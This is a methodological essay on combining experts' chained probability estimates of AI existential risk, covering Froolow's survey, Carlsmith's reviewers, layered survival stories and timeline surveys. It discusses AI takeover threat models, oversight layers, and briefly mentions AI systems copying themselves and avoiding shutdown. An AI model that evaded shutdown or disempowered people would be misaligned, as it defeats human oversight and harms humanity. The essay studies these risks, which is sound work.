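Chained estimates often draw on several experts, each of whom gives a probability for every step. If the experts who think one step likely also tend to think the other steps likely, mixing steps from different experts gives a different answer from keeping each expert's chain whole. This correlation across experts is separate from any dependence between the steps within one expert's chain, which the conditional probabilities already include.

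### Froolow's survey

In 2022 the forum writer Froolow published *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, which borrows a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to explain why humans see no sign of alien civilisations. Froolow surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. The questions followed Carlsmith's premises but assumed that someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), so no step depended on timelines. They also excluded cases where people deliberately give an AGI a catastrophic task.

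| Step, given the earlier ones | Average answer |
|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive to deploy | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives an AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| An AGI meets inputs that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% |
| Its power grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 57.0% |
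| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |

These averages multiply to 18.7 percent. To compute each one, Froolow converted each person's probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), took the geometric mean of the odds, and converted the result back to a probability.

A program then built 5,000 synthetic chains, drawing the answer for each step from a randomly chosen respondent. About half of the chains gave a risk below 3 percent, and about 5 percent gave a risk of 50 percent or more. The ordinary mean was about 9.6 percent and the geometric mean of odds was 1.6 percent. Froolow concluded that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3 percent. Froolow reasoned that a single low answer makes the product low, and no high answer can offset it because no probability exceeds 1.

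But the number of very low and very high chains depends on whether low answers tend to come from the same people. In the comments on the essay, a reader suggested a simple check, which was to multiply each respondent's own six answers. Froolow reported the result:

| Chains | Ordinary mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Scrambled across respondents | 9.6% | 1.6% |
| Each respondent's own answers | 17.3% | 2.3% |

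If people's answers to different questions were unrelated, the two rows would differ only because of chance and some missing answers. Scrambling amounts to multiplying the steps' ordinary means, so the gap between 9.6 and 17.3 percent is mostly the covariance added by a shared influence on the answers. Froolow judged that scrambling might lower the result by about half, but did not consider this a decisive problem when the uncertainty spans orders of magnitude.

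The geometric mean changes less because the logarithm of a chain's probability is the sum of the logarithms of its steps' probabilities, and the average of a sum is the same however the answers are matched up. Scrambling the answers therefore leaves the geometric mean of the *probabilities* unchanged, and odds are almost equal to probabilities when both are small. This makes the essay's headline figure of 1.6 percent a poor way to detect correlation.

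The geometric mean of the odds is also a poor guide to betting, as another reader argued. Suppose a catastrophe requires two coins to land heads. One coin is fair, and the other lands heads either 2 or 98 percent of the time, with equal chances of each. The probability of the catastrophe is either 1 or 49 percent, so the fair price for a bet on it is the average, 25 percent of the payout. The geometric mean of the odds gives only 9 percent.

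### The defence of independence

Froolow called the method "incredibly brittle" to correlated steps. Froolow's example was that if copying a human brain turns out to be the best route to AGI, the arrival of AGI and easy alignment might go together, so drawing the two answers separately would be wrong. Froolow still defended independence as a reasonable approximation, on three grounds.

One was the lack of theoretical work making a strong case that particular premises are correlated. Froolow did know of a possible mechanism. If AI is more revolutionary than people expect, the incentives to deploy it, its exposure to powerful inputs and the difficulty of stopping it could all increase together, which would affect at least three of the six steps.

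Froolow also relied on a check that merged some steps, leaving four numbers to draw instead of six. The geometric mean hardly changed. This is weak evidence because the program still drew the four numbers from different people, so the check kept together only the answers within each merged step. The geometric mean would also hardly have changed in any case.

The remaining ground was a table of correlations between the survey's answers. It showed more correlation than chance would produce, mostly involving the question about how hard alignment is, and more positive correlations than negative. Froolow took the positive ones as some evidence of a general factor of optimism, but thought them too weak to change the conclusions. Comparing whole and scrambled chains is a more direct test because it combines all the correlations into the one number that matters, which nearly doubles.

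### Aida and Bjorn

A commenter illustrated the problem with two imaginary experts. Aida gives 10 percent to each of six steps, so her chain has a probability of one in a million. Bjorn gives 99 percent to each, and his chain comes to 94 percent. Someone who trusts them equally could combine them in several ways:

| Method | Probability of the chain |
|---|---|
| Average the two whole chains | 47% |
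| Average the two answers at each step, then multiply | 2.6% |
| Take the geometric mean of the odds of the two whole chains | 0.4% |
| Take the geometric mean of the odds at each step, then multiply | 21% |

Taking the geometric mean and dividing the chain into steps are separate choices, but the commenter, comparing 47 percent with 0.4 percent, treated them as similar in effect. The 0.4 percent comes from combining two complete chains, and it is low only because of the geometric mean. With ordinary averages, dividing the chain into steps lowers the estimate from 47 percent to 0.545⁶, or 2.6 percent.

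Scrambling would also produce the 2.6 percent. Each of the six steps can come from either Aida or Bjorn, which gives 64 combinations, and the one that takes all six from Bjorn contributes more than half of the 2.6 percent. In 50 of the 64, each expert supplies between two and four steps. Scrambling therefore assumes that each expert is probably right about some steps and wrong about others, whereas averaging the whole chains assumes that one of them is right throughout.

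The commenter found the second assumption more plausible when one person is more optimistic at *every* step, because the two people then probably see the world differently. Under that assumption, if the first step occurs, the probability that Bjorn is right rises from 50 to 91 percent, so his answers to the remaining five steps deserve more weight, which scrambling does not give them.

Froolow replied that 0.4 percent is the better summary, since an average of 47 percent treats Aida's one in a million as if it were about 1 percent. The average does treat it that way, but this isn't an error for someone who gives both experts equal weight. If there is an even chance that the risk is 94 percent, the overall risk is at least 47 percent, however small the other estimate is. Froolow's further point, that no single number shows how far apart the experts are, is more persuasive.

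The bounds, unlike the averages, are the same whether an analyst keeps each expert's step estimates together or mixes them across experts. Aida gives the lowest probability at every step and Bjorn the highest, so by the same-direction rule the range is from one in a million to 94 percent. An analyst with no weights for the two experts therefore does not need to work out how their answers are linked.

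### Carlsmith's reviewers

Twelve reviewers of Carlsmith's argument gave their own probabilities, and nine of them gave one for each of the six premises. The last column of the table shows the product of the six probabilities in each row.

| Reviewer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
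| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 44% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Anonymous | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2.3% |
| *Lowest at each step* | 25% | 20% | 0.1% | 10% | 0.5% | 50% | 0.000001% |
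| *Highest at each step* | 90% | 90% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 54% |

Multiplying each reviewer's own estimates gives results from 0.00002 to 44 percent. Multiplying the lowest and the highest values at each step gives 0.000001 to 54 percent. The upper ends are close because Kokotajlo gave or tied for the highest answer at four of the six steps and came close at the other two. The lower ends differ by a factor of about 18. Thorstad gave the lowest answers for premises 2, 3 and 5, but he was more pessimistic than several others about timelines, and he thought disempowerment, if it happened, would almost certainly be a catastrophe. Without him, the lowest result from a single reviewer is 0.4 percent, and the product of the lowest values is 0.02 percent.

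Mixing the reviewers' answers therefore does little harm for someone worried about the worst case. It raises the upper bound from 44 to 54 percent by combining the anonymous reviewer's answers on premises 1 and 3 with Kokotajlo's on the rest, a set of answers that no reviewer gave.

Averages are more sensitive. The nine products have a mean of 11.2 percent, whereas multiplying the mean answers at each step gives 5.6 percent. Multiplying each person's own answers before averaging therefore doubles the result, much as in Froolow's survey. One person does not explain the gap, which remains without Kokotajlo (7.1 versus 4.0 percent) and without Thorstad (12.6 versus 7.8 percent).

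Timelines contribute little to the doubling. For premises 2 to 6 alone, the mean of the reviewers' own products is 16 percent and the product of the means is 9 percent. Most of the correlation is therefore among the five premises about what happens once powerful AI is feasible. The strongest correlation between two premises is 0.91, between the difficulty of alignment (premise 3) and permanent disempowerment (premise 5). Its exact size means little because it is the largest of 15 correlations calculated from nine people's estimates, but it remains 0.86 without Thorstad.

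Some reviewers objected to the chain itself. Kokotajlo put the overall risk at 65 percent, well above the 44 percent that his six answers imply. He worried about the multiple-stage fallacy and thought that much of the optimism about the separate steps depended on *warning shots*, accidents bad enough to alarm people but not fatal. Nate Soares shared the worry about multiple stages and did not estimate every premise. He gave 85 percent for timelines, 95 percent for hard alignment given those timelines, and, in place of several later steps, 95 percent for a catastrophe from deployed systems. The product is 77 percent, and he put the risk above that.

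### Survival stories

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, turn the chain around and ask how humanity might survive. They describe four layers of protection:

1. *Technical plateau*: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
2. *Cultural plateau*: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
3. *Alignment*: extremely powerful AI systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity.
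4. *Oversight*: people can reliably detect and disable the systems that do have destructive goals.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four layers fail. Cappelen and colleagues multiply the layers' probabilities of failure, each conditional on the previous layers having failed, so the calculation does not require independence. A 50 percent chance of failure at each layer gives a 6.25 percent chance of destruction. The result is 0.01 percent for someone who puts the chance of failure at each layer at 10 percent, and 66 percent for someone who puts it at 90 percent.

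The optimist and the pessimist are in the same position as Aida and Bjorn. If they are equally credible, their estimates for the whole chain average 33 percent. Averaging their estimates at each layer first gives 50 percent per layer, and multiplying those averages gives 6.25 percent, the same as the moderate's estimate. A moderate answer at every layer is therefore much more reassuring than being unsure which extreme is right.

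The paper also calculates a range for a "hesitant pessimist" who gives each layer a 5 to 25 percent chance of success. Each layer then has a 75 to 95 percent chance of failure, and multiplying these across the four layers gives a range of 32 to 81 percent. (The paper prints the lower figure as 24 percent, which would follow from a 30 percent chance of success.) The range is correct as an outer bound because the numbers are conditional, and it is exact if one person could be equally hopeful about all four layers at once.

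Cappelen and colleagues also argue that the *challenges* facing the layers are structurally independent. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, disputes that the layers themselves are. The best way to oversee powerful AI will probably use other AI, which works only if that AI is aligned. If alignment has failed, this kind of oversight has failed too. Grossi starts from a 50 percent chance that oversight works, divides it equally between methods that need aligned AI and methods that do not, and removes the first half. Oversight then fails with probability 0.75 given that alignment has failed, and the risk becomes

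0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 9.4 percent.

This is an increase of one-half, although Grossi describes it as about one-third. Adding a third kind of oversight, which depends on a ban, raises the risk to 10.4 percent.

The exact figures deserve little weight because they come from the *principle of indifference*, which gives equal probability to possibilities that one has no reason to tell apart, and a different list of oversight methods would give different numbers. Grossi notes that the principle is controversial. Cappelen and colleagues could also answer that their 50 percent for oversight was already conditional on alignment failing. But people who fill in "50 percent" at each layer may well not have taken earlier failures into account, which was Yudkowsky's complaint about chained estimates in general. If the other three layers stay at 50 percent, the risk is 6.25 percent when oversight has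 a 50 percent chance of failing after alignment fails, and 12.5 percent when it is certain to fail.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne later replied to four commentaries on their paper, though not to Grossi's. They accepted Leonard Dung's point that people might survive in ways missing from the list, which makes their estimate an upper bound, but doubted that it was much too high. They were willing to count *scalable oversight*, in which weaker AI systems help control stronger ones, as part of the oversight layer. Including it makes the list more complete but also ties oversight more closely to alignment, because a misaligned weaker system may not help.

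Not every link between the layers raises the risk. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a system in 2030 that would have destroyed a small city if a safety technology had not stopped it. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody bans further research, and a stronger system later gets past the technology. Good early safety work might therefore make oversight more likely to succeed and a ban less likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ban fails with probability 0.9 and oversight with probability 0.4 if early safety work is good, and with probabilities 0.7 and 0.6 if it is poor. Multiplying the two figures within each case puts the probability that both fail between 0.36 and 0.42, while also allowing pairs from different cases widens the range to 0.28 to 0.54.

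### Timelines since 2021

Carlsmith gave premise 1 a probability of 65 percent by 2070, and the median among his twelve reviewers was 70 percent. Two years after his report, AI researchers already expected powerful systems sooner. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which the median researcher gave a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047. That term means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, which is more than Carlsmith's premise requires.

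The 2047 date is better read as a record of what researchers thought in 2023 than as a current forecast. According to the same review, answers to such surveys change substantially with how the question is framed, and experts have no track record of predicting AGI.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 researchers in the same 2023 survey answered a question about the risk of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent, which indicates that a minority gave very high answers. But we can't tell from separate medians for dates and risk whether the people who expect AI early also expect it to be dangerous.

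Froolow's survey gives slight evidence that experts' step estimates do not move together. Ten of the 42 respondents expected AGI in 2070 or later, and their answers did not differ significantly from the rest, but with a group that small the comparison can rule out only a large difference. Estimates from Carlsmith's reviewers are weak evidence of some connection, since those who gave premise 1 a higher probability tended to give higher probabilities to premises 3 and 5, but lower ones to premise 2.

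Shorter timelines affect a group's estimate in two ways if analysts keep each reviewer's chain whole. If premise 1 became certain, its factor would disappear from every chain, which would raise the reviewers' mean from 11.2 to 16 percent. Reviewers who had thought premise 1 likely would also deserve more weight because they had predicted it better, and this would raise the mean to 18 percent. Multiplying the average answers instead would give only 9 percent. All these figures assume the later answers would stay the same if AI arrived early, which is doubtful because there would be less time to prepare.

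### A common cause or general pessimism

The correlation between people's answers has two plausible explanations. One is a real common cause, where people disagree about a fact that affects several steps, such as the difficulty of alignment. The other is a general tendency towards optimism or pessimism that affects all of a person's answers.

The right way to average the same survey results can depend on which of these two explanations is correct. Suppose half of the respondents give 0.9 to each of six steps and half give 0.5. If they disagree about whether alignment is hard, and each group is right about its own world, this is the earlier example with two equally likely worlds, and the answer is 27 percent. If instead the true probability of every step is 0.7, and temperament moves people's answers up or down by 0.2, an analyst should average the answers to each step first so that the errors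 cancel, which gives 0.7⁶, or 12 percent. By the same reasoning, Froolow's 17.3 percent is the better mean if the correlation comes from a common cause, and 9.6 percent is better if it comes from temperament.

Under either explanation, the scrambled chains don't support the claim that we probably live in a world with a risk below 3 percent. If the estimates share a common cause, the possible worlds correspond to whole chains. The spread of answers reflects people's errors rather than a variety of possible worlds if temperament is the explanation. Scrambled chains describe the possible worlds only if people's disagreements about the different steps are real but unrelated, and in that case the respondents' own chains would have had about the same mean as the scrambled ones.

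The pattern of correlations gives some evidence about whether a common cause or temperament explains them. A common cause should link mainly the steps it affects, while temperament should link all of them. In Froolow's survey, most of the correlation involved the difficulty of alignment. Among Carlsmith's reviewers, the strongest link was between alignment and disempowerment, which makes sense because systems that are hard to align are also likely to be hard to correct. The anonymous reviewer's estimates seem to reflect a view about how the world works rather than temperament. The reviewer gave 80 percent to hard alignment and 90 percent to disempowerment but only 10 percent to premise 4, on the grounds that warning shots and feedback would probably prevent serious damage.

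*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual experts' estimates of AI risk, ranging from about 10 to 99.9 percent, and describes them as highly sensitive to assumptions about how AI will develop, how hard alignment is and how institutions will respond. Each assumption could affect an expert's estimates for several steps.

There is also evidence for temperament as an explanation. Twelve of the 15 correlations in the reviewers' estimates are positive, including some between premises with no obvious connection. Carlsmith's own estimate varied with his mood. Temperament might most influence answers to the vaguest questions, which would also produce a strong link between alignment and disempowerment. The samples of nine reviewers and 42 volunteers are too small to settle the matter.

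Agreement between respondents is no safer to interpret than correlation. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models to the question that the AI researchers answered in 2023. The models' median was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of their answers ranged from 3.5 to 15.8 percent, a much narrower range than the researchers'. But language models learn from much of the same text, so they may share mistakes, and a credal set made from their answers would probably be too narrow.

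Asking people what would change their minds is more informative than calculating further correlations. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes such an exercise with two groups of forecasters, one worried about AI and one sceptical. A major point of disagreement was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could do dangerous things such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics were generally unmoved by theoretical arguments but said real demonstrations would change their views. The worried group would be less worried if no such finding appeared by 2030.

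Both groups thus tied their overall estimates to an observable fact, which suggests that temperament was not the only reason they disagreed. A survey of step probabilities could likewise ask each respondent which of their six answers they would revise after such a finding, and by how much. If most people would revise several answers together, the finding bears on a common cause, and the analyst should keep each respondent's six answers together.
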